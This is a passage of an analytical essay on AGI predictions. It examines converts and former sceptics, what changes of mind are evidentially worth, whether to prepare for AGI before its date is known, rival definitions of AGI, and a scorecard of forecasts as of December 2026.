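Brooks had a sensible reason for trusting Hofstadter. He usually thought that technology executives who predicted human-level AI understood technology but not people, whereas Hofstadter had spent his life studying the mind and was horrified by his own conclusion. Brooks still tried to argue him out of it, saying that chatbots only piggyback on human thought. Brooks came away "not fully converted", but believing in AI's limits "a lot less fervently than I did last week".

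Hofstadter hadn't changed his mind as suddenly as Brooks believed. His podcast remarks amplified what he had been saying in private since at least 2014, according to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post on LessWrong. A comment on the post quotes a 2019 book by Melanie Mitchell, who was with Hofstadter in May 2014 when he met about 20 Google engineers and told them, "I am terrified. Terrified." Mitchell gives a similar account in Preposterous Universe's *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, recalling how passionately he said he hated and feared AI.

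Hofstadter's doubts went back further. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could do little except play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. By then a program called EMI had written a mazurka in the style of Chopin. Hofstadter had a pianist play it at the Eastman School of Music alongside a little-known mazurka by Chopin, and many of the faculty thought EMI's was the genuine one.

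The man who wrote the reassuring 2018 essay had told Google's engineers in 2014 that he was terrified. At the time he still strongly doubted that machines would soon surpass people, but by 2023 he seems to have lost most of that doubt. His estimate of how soon it would happen had changed far more than his feelings about it. This makes him a more thoughtful witness than the newsletter's headline suggested, but also a less surprising one, because he had feared this conclusion for years. Fear can lead people either to resist a belief or to think it more likely.

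Brooks's own scepticism wavered only briefly. A year later, in *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn’t*, Brooks (2024) was optimistic because he thought AI would be less powerful than its evangelists expected. He wrote that it lacked understanding, self-awareness and emotions, much as he had before he talked to Hofstadter, and that it would never be able to replace people. An authority's change of mind had moved him more than anything he had seen AI do, which may be why he returned to his earlier view so easily.

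### Converts of 2026

By autumn 2026 AI had solved famous mathematical problems, and people could change their minds about it just by following the news. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) is an unusually careful account of such a change. Fernando Borretti, a programmer and blogger, went from excited about AI to extremely worried. For each topic, he explains what he used to believe and why, and then what changed.

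- **Economics.** He used to reason that automation had replaced nearly all the jobs of 1790 and made people richer, so there would probably be something for him to do after AGI. He now asks why a state would keep paying people who have neither economic nor political power.
- **Alignment**, meaning getting AI to want what people want. He had hoped it would be a normal engineering problem, because early chatbots seemed so human and understood morality well. He thinks that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has since made models more capable but also harder to understand and worse behaved.
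- **Control.** He had assumed that people would want to stay in charge. He now expects them to hand over power willingly, partly because so many already let AI write for them and consult it like an oracle.

Borretti describes his change of mind about control as a "slow, gradual accumulation of tiny little grains of evidence". This is less exciting than a single moment of conversion, such as an evening with Sydney, but much more useful, because it gives readers more than one thing to accept or reject. They can accept what he writes about alignment, where he links to an investigation of a real incident, and reject his economics, where he mostly found new arguments rather than new facts.

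His scepticism was also about whether AGI would be bad for people, not whether it was near, which is the question that matters most for Klein and Roose, so his change of mind doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had doubted a claim closer to the columnists' own. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a blog post in which he admits that Eliezer Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes, "and you and I were wrong about it." He grants that Yudkowsky's followers can look like a cult, but argues that people no longer have to rely on extrapolation, because the evidence is in "the front-page news".

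Aaronson's test is to imagine sending the news of September 2026 back twenty years and ask whether his younger self would have called it the beginning of a singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything. He thinks the answer is yes. The test stops him from quietly raising the standard each time AI meets it, but it relies on his memory of how he thought in 2006.

The comedian Michael Ian Black came to believe AGI was near in two weeks. In *I, for One, Welcome Our Shirt-Folding Overlords*, published on 4 December 2026, he recalls ranting about AI to a friend for fifteen minutes while driving home from a poker room. He had won $960, but explained that it hardly mattered because in ten or twenty years either everyone would be dead or nobody would really use money. The friend told him, "You sound like somebody who just converted to a religion."

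Black candidly admits that he can't tell how many of the headlines to believe and that he had never known much about the Riemann hypothesis. He doesn't describe any earlier doubts, so he seems to have gone from not thinking about AI to thinking about little else. Readers can learn something from his account about how the news of late 2026 struck an ordinary person, but it adds almost nothing to the news itself.

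### What a change of mind is worth

The best reason to listen to converts is that they believe something against their inclination. Suppose a sceptic has a 50 percent chance of coming round if AGI is near and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. An enthusiast has a 95 percent chance of believing it is near if it is, and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. The sceptic's conversion has a likelihood ratio of 5, and the enthusiast's belief has a ratio of only about 1.2. (These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two people is realistic.)

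Converts also used to make the sceptics' arguments, so they can explain which ones failed and what replaced them, as Borretti does. People who have never changed their minds about AGI often describe the other side badly.

The calculation works only for a sceptic the reader was already following. Among 20 sceptics with those odds, about ten would convert if AGI were near and two if it weren't. A newspaper that wanted two conversion stories could find them in either case, and it would be unlikely to run eighteen columns by sceptics who hadn't changed their minds. To learn much from the converts, a reader needs to know how many sceptics didn't change their minds and how many believers became sceptics.

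Converts also describe their old beliefs from memory. Strong doubt and a sudden change make a better story, so they can exaggerate their earlier doubt without meaning to. Hofstadter's case shows how easily other people can make a convert's story neater too, and Marcus did something similar to Klein. The obvious remedy is a dated record of the earlier beliefs, and Klein and Roose deserve credit for leaving one.

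A convert has also been wrong at least once, either before or after converting. If Yudkowsky was right about AI and Aaronson was wrong, a reader might reasonably ask why Aaronson's opinion should now count for more. One answer is that Yudkowsky would have said much the same whatever happened, whereas Aaronson waited for evidence. But a warning is less useful the later it comes, and the most cautious converts give theirs last.

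### "I was a sceptic"

People who describe paranormal experiences very often begin by saying they used to be sceptics. Lamont (2007), in *Paranormal Belief and the Avowal of Prior Scepticism*, argues that they do this to avoid seeming gullible. The habit dates back to at least 1877, when a prominent spiritualist wrote that he had come to believe in spirits "in spite of a bitterly opposed state of mind".

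Lamont's best example is Jonathan Margolis, a journalist who wrote a biography of the spoon-bender Uri Geller. Margolis tells readers early on that he started out considerably sceptical, and lists his earlier articles as proof. He concludes that the evidence for Geller is "utterly compelling". Reviewers cited his earlier scepticism in the book's favour. Lamont observes that Margolis would hardly have begun by stressing his prejudice if he had concluded that Geller was a fraud.

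Margolis could document his earlier doubt, and he still vouched for a man whose feats stage magicians have long explained as tricks. A record of doubt can show that a convert is sincere, but it doesn't show whether the evidence that changed their mind was good.

Anna Stone, a psychologist at the University of East London, tested whether readers find a paranormal story more believable when the narrator claims to have been a sceptic. Pacific Standard's *How to Make a Paranormal Event Seem Believable* describes the experiment. Undergraduates read about either a dream that seemed to foretell a car accident or a sudden thought of an old friend who turned out to be in hospital. Each story had three versions with the same event, but the narrator had been sceptical of the paranormal, uninterested in it or a firm believer. Readers were significantly more likely to call the event paranormal when the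 narrator had been a sceptic, although most still attributed it to coincidence.

The narrator's earlier opinion had no bearing on whether a dream could predict an accident. It was some evidence of the narrator's judgement, so giving it a little weight wasn't foolish. But the experiment shows that the opening can make people more inclined to believe something that is almost certainly false.

### The environmentalist who changed his mind

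Lyons and colleagues ran a larger experiment on a claim with good scientific support. Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist, helped lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops but later decided that they were safe and useful. He explained his change of mind in a speech to a farming conference in 2013. In 2017, the researchers showed each of 727 American adults one of three edited videos of the speech, then asked what they thought of GM food, Lynas and his arguments.

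| What Lynas explained | Length | Viewers who thought he had changed his mind | Rating of his arguments | Rating of his credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why GM crops are good | 1:30 | 54% | Baseline | Baseline |
| His old beliefs and his new ones | 1:23 | 92% | +0.28 | +0.02 |
| The same, plus how he changed his mind | 3:15 | 91% | +0.28 | +0.13 |

The ratings used seven-point scales, and the statistical models included 597 of the participants. The gains for his arguments were statistically significant, but those for his credibility were not. Better opinions of his arguments went with slightly warmer attitudes to GM food, a difference of about 0.15 on a scale where a typical person differed from the average by 0.75. With the other paths in the published model included, the overall gain was roughly 0.08 for the short conversion and 0.13 for the long one.

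Lynas's switching sides didn't make people trust him more, although the researchers had thought it might. It did make them find his arguments stronger, even though the facts in favour of GM crops were much the same in all three videos. Explaining how he had changed his mind had no measurable further effect.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the conversion from the effect of the rebuttal, because the two conversion videos also rebutted common objections, which Lynas could have done without ever having believed them. More than half the people who saw the plain video thought he had changed his mind anyway, which probably made the difference look smaller. The researchers also asked about GM food before they asked about the arguments, so some people may have rated the arguments highly because they already liked the conclusion.

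A convert's influence also depends on the subject. Most participants knew little about GM crops and didn't feel strongly about them. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?* quotes Lyons as more optimistic about changing minds on issues that ideology hasn't "totally polluted". AGI was perhaps such an issue for most Times readers in early 2023, but by 2025 many of those who commented on Roose's column had firm opinions about AI and about Roose.

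University of Kansas' *Study finds conversion messages effective in reaching vaccine-hesitant populations* (2022) describes a Covid vaccine study with a different result. Jeff Conlin and colleagues had people read either plain advocacy or a message from "Jamie", who had been hesitant until a brother-in-law who was a doctor explained that the vaccines were safe. Jamie's message worked better than plain advocacy on people who were very hesitant themselves, because of Jamie's credibility. The response of people who weren't hesitant depended instead on how much they argued against the message in their heads.

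If the same holds for AI, a former sceptic will appeal most to readers who share the old doubts. Klein's admission that he had thought AI's builders were nuts would then appeal to readers who still think so. It would have less effect on someone who has used AI systems for years and doubts only how soon AGI will arrive.

### People who moved the other way

Some believers have become sceptics, though they are harder to find in newspapers. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out and for years thought uncontrolled superintelligence was the most serious threat to humanity's survival. The physicist David Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity then persuaded them that the usual argument rests on a mistaken philosophy of knowledge, prediction and what it is to be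 a person.

This story has the same structure as Klein's, with the beliefs swapped. Lamont noticed the same symmetry in arguments about the paranormal, where sceptics like to mention that they used to believe. Former sceptics mention their old view to avoid looking gullible, and former believers do it to avoid looking narrow-minded. A reader who finds Klein more credible for having doubted should also find this author more credible for having believed.

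The two stories don't cancel out exactly, because they rest on different grounds. Deutsch's arguments are in print, so anyone can judge this conversion by reading them instead of the author's life story. Anyone can also check Aaronson's reasons by looking up the mathematics that AI has produced. The date Klein gave in 2025 came from people whose reasons his listeners never heard, so the listeners had to rely more on the fact that he had once been doubtful.

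## Whether to prepare before the date is known

Kevin Roose made one argument that doesn't depend on trusting anybody's date: people should start preparing for AGI at once, even if it comes in 2036 instead of 2026. The argument seems to rest on four premises:

1. AGI would change so much that being unready for it would do great harm.
2. It could plausibly arrive within about ten years.
3. Getting ready takes years.
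4. Getting ready early costs little, even if AGI comes late.

Someone can accept all four and still think that 2026 was an absurd guess.

### Testing the premises

Few sceptics dispute the stakes, but Marcus doubts a related claim, that whoever builds AGI first will gain a lasting advantage. He asks whether a six-month lead would produce an undefeatable superweapon or "just a modest uptick in GDP", and he expects rivals to copy almost anything useful very quickly. Unlike Roose's argument, arguments for racing China depend on this claim.

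The second premise requires much less than a forecast. Marcus's "almost zero" covered only the following two to three years. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, a reply to a later article of his, grants that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a botched launch but maintains that AGI within years, not decades, "remains a very real possibility". The mathematical discoveries of 2026 make that possibility harder to deny. Still, Roose's argument holds if the date is wrong by ten years but not if it is wrong by fifty, since a school curriculum written in 2025 for the arrival of AGI would be useless long before 2075.

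The third premise depends on whether preparing takes longer than the warning allows. A government that needs five years to prepare can safely wait for a clear warning if it comes six years ahead, but if it comes only two years ahead, waiting leaves the government three years short.

Klein told Ben Buchanan that the federal government was too slow at modernising its technology and working across agencies, and Buchanan agreed. But governments can move fast in an obvious emergency. Three days after that interview came out, the economist Tyler Cowen recorded a conversation with Klein, *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (Cowen, 2025). In it, Klein praises Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use, because officials looked for every possible shortage, down to the vials. He also recalls scientists working on a vaccine against all coronaviruses who spent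 much of their time trying to find monkeys to test it on, a shortage that can't be fixed overnight even when an emergency speeds up paperwork.

The fourth premise is true of only some preparations. In a few months, a few economists could draft a plan for dealing with mass unemployment, whereas data centres cost many billions of dollars.

### The comparison with Covid

Klein's 2023 column and the most widely read AI essay of early 2026 both compared AI with the first weeks of Covid. Klein remembered when lockdowns were clearly coming "and yet normalcy reigned". He suspected that some of the pandemic's lasting damage came from having to make policy as fast as the virus spread. If he is right, a government that starts early can finish sooner and also has time to argue about what to do.

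The 2026 essay was "Something Big Is Happening" by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup. It came out on X in February and had 75 million views by X's count, according to Read in *A.I.'s pandemic moment*. Fortune ran a shorter version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). Shumer begins it by asking readers to think back to February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long on a weird corner of the internet. He thought AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

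Like the columnists, Shumer relied on personal experience. He would describe an app to an AI, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished work that was better than his own. The managing partner of a large law firm had told him that AI became significantly more useful for his work every couple of months. Shumer concluded from this, and from predictions by people in the industry, that nothing people do on a computer was safe "in the medium term". He had much more direct experience of what AI could do in programming than in law or medicine.

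The comparison fits in that institutions are slow and steady doubling looks unimportant until quite late. If infections double every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in a month.

AI's doublings take much longer than Covid's did. METR measured one doubling about every seven months for software tasks. At that rate, ten doublings would take almost six years, or three if they came twice as fast. Three years is short for a legislature, but far more time than anyone had to prepare for Covid in February 2020.

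The virus was also easier to measure than AGI. Health officials could count cases and deaths, and they knew roughly what the disease did and that keeping people apart would slow it. Within weeks the numbers showed that people who had dismissed the threat were wrong. For AI, benchmarks measure what a model can do but not how much harm it will cause, and there is no agreed precaution equivalent to staying at home.

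In *AI Is Not Covid*, the tech broadcaster John Coogan adds that Covid cases could not keep growing exponentially because the virus would have run out of people to infect. He thinks AI has far more room to grow, which makes the comparison too reassuring in one respect. But he expects its growth to feel like a series of spurts and plateaus, with bottlenecks and "time to adjust". He also expects the effects to be very uneven. Almost anyone could catch Covid, but he thinks patients will still want a human surgeon for some time. One of his readers called AI "reverse COVID" because people who work with their hands or face to face have the least to fear from it.

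Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* makes the related objection that Covid was "indifferent to human institutions", while AI has to get through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules before it changes anything. This is a good reason to expect a hospital to replace its staff slowly, but a hospital that takes two years to approve an AI product can still suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack in the meantime.

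Covid is also a poor example. People remember the warnings of February 2020 because they came true, but plenty of warnings that sounded just as mad came to nothing. Toilet paper is a poor example too, because people who stockpiled it took the danger seriously but prepared by buying something that does nothing against a virus.

### Shumer's advice

Two AI policy specialists, Chilson and Frazier (2026), object in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing...* that the comparison encourages panicked, protective behaviour, which they say wasn't well calibrated even for an actual pandemic. Shumer later said he hadn't meant to scare anyone. They reply that an essay opening with a disease that killed millions is bound to scare people.

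Their criticism fits the opening of Shumer's essay better than its advice. He tells readers to build up savings, be careful about new debt, pay $20 a month for a good model and spend an hour a day trying new things with it. An hour a day for six months is about 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks. That is a lot of time, but many office workers would get some of it back even if AI never improved again.

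Shumer's advice is fairly mild for such a warning. He calls AI "a general substitute for cognitive work" and says it will also get better at whatever people retrain for. If he is right, a few months' savings won't help for long. Individuals can't do much about an upheaval of that size, which is why Klein kept asking what governments would do.

Read expected another slump to follow this wave of excitement, and told his readers not to change their lives, careers or finances because of an essay on X. He suggested deindustrialisation and the internet as better comparisons. Both took decades, and anyone watching only the main economic statistics might have missed where the change was happening.

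Deindustrialisation is a worrying precedent for Roose's argument because it suggests that an early start doesn't help if people don't use it. There was plenty of time to prepare, yet Klein told Buchanan that the country had handled the job losses from trade with China very badly, and that this was a large part of why Donald Trump was president.

### Preparations that are costly if the forecast is wrong

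Marcus's main objection was that governments and companies were already preparing, at great expense. He named two of the policies that Klein and Buchanan had discussed: export controls on chips and huge infrastructure investments, which also harm the environment. He thought these policies "rest almost entirely on the assumption that AGI is nigh" and that large language models will lead to it. If the models don't, the United States may be wasting enormous resources and fighting over the wrong technology.

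Buchanan had defended the chip controls as good policy whatever one expects of the future. His best example doesn't require AGI. He told Klein that more powerful AI would help a country break into its rivals' networks and analyse what it found there, and he didn't want China to have that ability when the United States lacked it. So Marcus's "almost entirely" is too strong. But the controls are worth more if AGI is close. A lead of a year or two could matter a great deal in 2027, whereas by 2040 China would have had many years to develop its own chips.

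Infrastructure is a mixed case. A power line built for AI in 2026 will still be useful in 2040, but the chips in the data centre it supplies will be obsolete.

SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025) goes further than either policy. It recommends "moonshot" programmes to build AGI, modelled on efforts like the Manhattan Project. Such programmes would be a very expensive mistake if AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet. Marcus wanted the government to hedge by paying for research into other approaches, and he was disappointed that Klein and Buchanan hardly mentioned research.

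Some preparations are easy to start but hard to reverse. Cowen asked Klein whether the first step in preparing the federal government for AGI was to lay people off, though he soon allowed that it might be the second or third. He pointed out that the image company Midjourney had only eight employees when it was most innovative. He thought decades of accumulated rules made gradual reform hopeless, and that later administrations could rehire anyone they needed.

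Klein agreed that the hiring and firing rules were archaic, but he wanted to see the AI working before anyone lost a job to it. He knew people at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau who had been getting money back for scam victims, and he expected AI to make scams more common. Firing those people in 2025 would remove a protection just before the public needed it most. Klein is more persuasive here, because Cowen's plan does damage immediately, while its benefits depend on technology that most agencies couldn't yet use.

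Preparing for AGI also takes attention that could go to present problems. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of inevitable AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" about the harm AI is already doing. That can happen, but it doesn't have to, since a law protecting workers from bad uses of AI would help both now and later.

### Nobody could say what preparing meant

On the day Roose's column came out, Timothy B. Lee wrote in the newsletter Understanding AI that lots of people wanted policymakers to take AGI seriously, and asked, "But what does that mean?"

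Klein had already asked Buchanan this question, pressing him hardest on jobs. He worried about 19-year-olds studying marketing, because new companies might soon have one person overseeing seven AI systems. He asked what people in the White House had come up with. Buchanan answered that a serious response would need Congress to act, which was "not in the cards", so the discussions had been "more of an intellectual exercise" than a policy one. Klein replied that policies begin as intellectual exercises.

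The two discussed the usual answers and liked none of them. Both doubted that retraining would be enough. Buchanan was also uneasy about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he thought people need something meaningful to do each day.

This is a serious objection to Roose, because telling people to prepare is empty if nobody can say how. Klein had given another reason for doubt in 2023, when he wrote that people can plan for what they can predict but that what was coming would be "weirder". If he is right, plans made now are less likely to fit what happens.

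The two objections can go into one rough calculation. A measure is worth taking now if its cost is less than these three numbers multiplied together:

(chance that AGI comes soon) × (chance that the measure turns out to be the right one) × (harm it would then prevent)

"Soon" here means before people who waited would have been ready. The table uses invented numbers, with the harm prevented set at $50 billion.

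| Measure | Cost | Chance it is the right one | Worth it if the chance of AGI soon is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and well understood | $1 billion | 100% | 2% |
| Cheap but speculative | $1 billion | 10% | 20% |
| Costly but well understood | $20 billion | 100% | 40% |
| Costly and speculative | $20 billion | 10% | Never worth it |

Roose's argument strongly supports the measure in the first row, and no forecast justifies the one in the last. Whether the two in between are worth taking depends on when one expects AGI to arrive. The calculation leaves out any benefit a measure would bring without AGI. If that benefit exceeds the cost, the measure is worth taking on any timeline.

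### What is worth doing on any timeline

Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* recommends policies that are "robust to a wide range of possible scenarios". Its own recommendations then begin with energy and computing infrastructure, part of the spending that Marcus thought depended on AGI being near, so people can agree on the principle and still disagree about what it covers. Several of the measures that Klein, Buchanan and others mentioned pass fairly easily:

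- **Faster drug trials.** Klein expected AI to propose many more promising drugs than the testing system could handle. He wanted to make it easier to find animals and volunteers, and suggested considering human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. Patients would benefit from quicker trials whoever, or whatever, had discovered the drug.
- **Better computer security.** Buchanan worried most about old power systems and servers, some perhaps two decades old. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner praises a federal order that tells the government's cybersecurity agency to help the operators of critical infrastructure get AI defence tools. Ordinary criminals attack these systems too.
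- **Sharing safety test results.** This was the one thing the Biden administration required of AI companies, and Buchanan said some of their chief executives put the cost at one day of an employee's work.
- **Plans for job losses.** Klein wanted "some ideas on the shelf" in case the disruption was severe. He had used the same image on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he explained that ideas belong on a shelf that other people can reach, not in a drawer. A plan for sudden unemployment would also be useful in an ordinary recession.

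The last item is the best answer to the complaint that nobody knows what to do. Officials who can't tell which future is coming can, with little effort, draft plans for several and throw most of them away.

Measures that would really restrain AI are harder to justify without a date. On the same podcast, according to 80,000 Hours' transcript, Klein suggested that Congress could require companies to explain how their systems work before releasing them. He thought a strict enough rule would make the major systems of the time illegal, because the companies didn't know how to meet it. Banning those systems might be a small sacrifice if dangerous AI were two years away, but a very large one if it were thirty. In the Buchanan interview, Klein cited nuclear power as a warning. Its advocates believe that frightening accidents, most of which killed few people, led to so much regulation that the industry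 never recovered.

A few preparations work better if AGI comes late. Chilson and Frazier support a tax credit for businesses that train their workers to use AI. The credit would help workers who need new skills now, and it is sensible if AI remains a tool for many years. But if AI could do almost any cognitive task by 2028, many of those workers would have trained for jobs that it could do without them.

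## What would count as AGI, and how the predictions stand in December 2026

Scoring a prediction about AGI requires a way to tell whether AGI has arrived. In April 2025 Max Read told CJR that the term had no widely accepted, measurable definition. He also disliked the way people treat AGI as a threshold that will be crossed all at once. He argued that AI develops gradually and is already changing business, culture and politics, and that talk of a threshold confuses readers about this. He wanted journalists to drop the term, which they could do without denying that AI works.

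Read is surely right that there won't be a morning when everyone agrees that AGI has arrived, but a gradual process can still have a before and an after. Nobody can name the day a child learned to read, yet a prediction that the child will be reading by age seven can turn out plainly right or wrong. Predictions about AGI are harder to score because people use very different tests for it, and a system could pass one years before another.

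### The rival tests

Roose's forecast comes true if a company merely says it has built AGI. Anyone can check this by reading the news, but whether a company makes that announcement depends on its boldness and commercial interests as well as its technology.

Ben Buchanan defines AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. His definition doesn't specify how many exceptions "almost" allows, or which human the machine has to match. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, cites a stricter version, under which AGI must have the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage drew up a 10-point list to make this concrete. It includes mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Hardly any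 well-educated adults could write a screenplay that good, so that item sets a higher standard than the definition does.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much of that work is physical, so a very capable chatbot might pass Buchanan's test and fail this one.

The consultancy Forrester used a much weaker definition. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals by itself in different fields, learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. It later declared in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that such software existed. Forrester deserves credit for writing its test down in advance, but software could have all these abilities and still be bad at most jobs.

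The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", asks when AI could replace the best AI researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI company choosing between the world's best human researchers without AI and AI without human researchers. If the company would prefer the AI, that AI is a "Superhuman AI Researcher". The test covers a whole job, including parts that benchmarks miss, and passing it matters because such a system could speed up its own improvement. But no company will ever face exactly this choice, and outsiders would have to rely on what the company told them. The system could also be very bad at other kinds of work, so it needn't be AGI in Buchanan's sense.

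### The $100 billion clause

One definition of AGI used to have legal consequences. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI said that Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, which meant that the two companies needed a way to tell. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording over the years:

- **2023.** According to a report in The Information the following year, the companies agreed that AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
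- **October 2025.** A new agreement said that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.
- **April 2026.** The companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would last until 2032 whatever happened.

Willison concludes that the clause is dead, and The Decoder also reports that it has gone.

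The $100 billion test at least offered a way to measure AGI, which Read had complained nobody could do, but it measured profit. A company could earn that much by showing advertisements to a billion chatbot users, and a machine that could do any job might earn very little if competitors sold something just as good.

Read warned in 2025 that journalists who treated AGI as real were doing Sam Altman a favour, partly because declaring AGI would let OpenAI break with Microsoft. By the time OpenAI started talking as if AGI had arrived, in September 2026, a declaration would no longer have had that effect. A panel of outside experts also no longer had to rule on such a declaration, as it might have had to before April.

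### Tyler Cowen and o3

On 16 April 2025, six weeks after Klein's interview with Buchanan, OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." He suggested that readers ask o3 lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and thought that AGI, like pornography, might be something people know when they see it.

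Cowen soon softened this a little. In a second post, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he said he didn't mind if people chose another name for o3. He granted that it made mistakes and that simple questions could trick it, but maintained that it "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast range of topics.

In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, Marcus harshly criticized Cowen, saying he had ignored every earlier definition of AGI, including those of the people who coined the term, and hadn't explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models didn't. Marcus also cited a test by Colin Fraser in which o3 got about 87 percent of sums with fairly large numbers right, though a pocket calculator would get them all right.

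o3 is a hard case because it would probably have beaten any single person in a quiz covering tax law, organic chemistry and Roman history, and nobody in 2015 would have called that a narrow skill. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick proposed the term "Jagged AGI" as a compromise. He meant AI that is superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that they often need expertise to know where it fails (quoted in Willison, 2025).

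By Buchanan's definition, o3 wasn't AGI. Answering questions is only part of most jobs, and o3 couldn't be left alone for a week to do the rest. By Cowen's standard, the date AGI arrives also matters much less. He wrote in the same post that AGI is "not much of a social event per se", since people will take a long time to use it properly, and he didn't expect share prices to move much. If he was right about o3, AGI arrived almost two years before Klein's callers expected it, without the upheaval they feared.

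### The companies that have claimed AGI

Roose predicted that "one or more A.I. companies" would claim to have created AGI. By December 2026 people at three companies had said something of the kind:

- **December 2025.** Integral AI, a small company, announced an "AGI-capable model" that it described as "still in its infancy".
- **March 2026.** Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had arrived. The test was whether AI could build a company worth $1 billion. TechSpot quotes Huang's proviso, "you didn't say forever", so a company that boomed and then collapsed would apparently count. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, contrasts the claim with recent research papers that say AGI hasn't been achieved.
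- **3 September 2026.** Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era."
- **6 September 2026.** Huang wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so.

Huang was praising other companies' models, and Integral AI claimed only that its infant model was capable of AGI. Roose's forecast therefore depends mainly on Brockman, whose remarks reporters described differently. Fried (2026) wrote in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company itself was presenting Astra as the likely onset of AGI. Constantin (2026) has an unhedged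 headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

A reporter asked Brockman if OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler thought this made AGI a marketing term.

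It still seems fair to score Roose's forecast as correct. He predicted that a company would claim to have achieved AGI, and the president of the best-known AI company told reporters at a product launch that he believed it had. A strict judge could require a formal declaration and leave the question open until the end of 2027. Either way, Roose was predicting what companies would say about AI, which is easier than predicting what AI would be able to do.

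### The scores

The table gives the main dated predictions, with two undated or loosely dated ones, as they stood on 5 December 2026.

| Who and when | What they predicted | Deadline | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, March 2025 | AI companies "will claim they've created an artificial general intelligence" | End of 2027 | A company's claim | Correct, on a fair reading |
| Roose, March 2025 | AGI itself in 2026 | End of 2026 | Almost any cognitive task | Probably wrong, with 26 days left |
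| Klein's callers, March 2025 | AGI in two to three years, during Trump's term | March 2027 to March 2028, or January 2029 at the latest | Almost any cognitive task | Open |
| Buchanan, March 2025 | Transformative AI likely by the end of the decade | End of the decade | Large economic and social effects | Open |
| Marcus, March 2025 | The chance of AGI in two to three years is "almost zero" | March 2028 | Almost any cognitive task | Open, but it looks overconfident |
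| Kokotajlo, May 2025 | Superintelligence in about 2028 | About the end of 2028 | Better than the best humans at everything | Open |
| Klein, March 2023 | Coming systems will make those of 2023 "look like toys", and change will be too fast for society | None | None agreed | Right about the systems, much less so about society so far |
| Read, February 2026 | Excitement about AI agents "will likely bottom out later this year or early next" | Early 2027 | Limits become clear and excitement fades | Open, with little sign of it so far |

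AGIRecord still lists Roose's prediction of AGI in 2026 as open. The best argument for the prediction is the range of work Astra can do. Fried reports that OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while looking for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI says Astra can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return from a wage statement.

The case against is that AI still has trouble with things most people find easy. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an older model than Astra, to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours". Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted in late November that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam, so he presumably thinks it can't yet, whereas children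 learn unfamiliar games every day. A system that needs supervision for simple chores could meet Roose's definition only if "almost" allows many exceptions.

The period in which Klein's callers expected AGI hasn't begun. If Astra is AGI, their prediction was about six months too late. Otherwise, the prediction can't be judged yet.

### How to score "almost zero"

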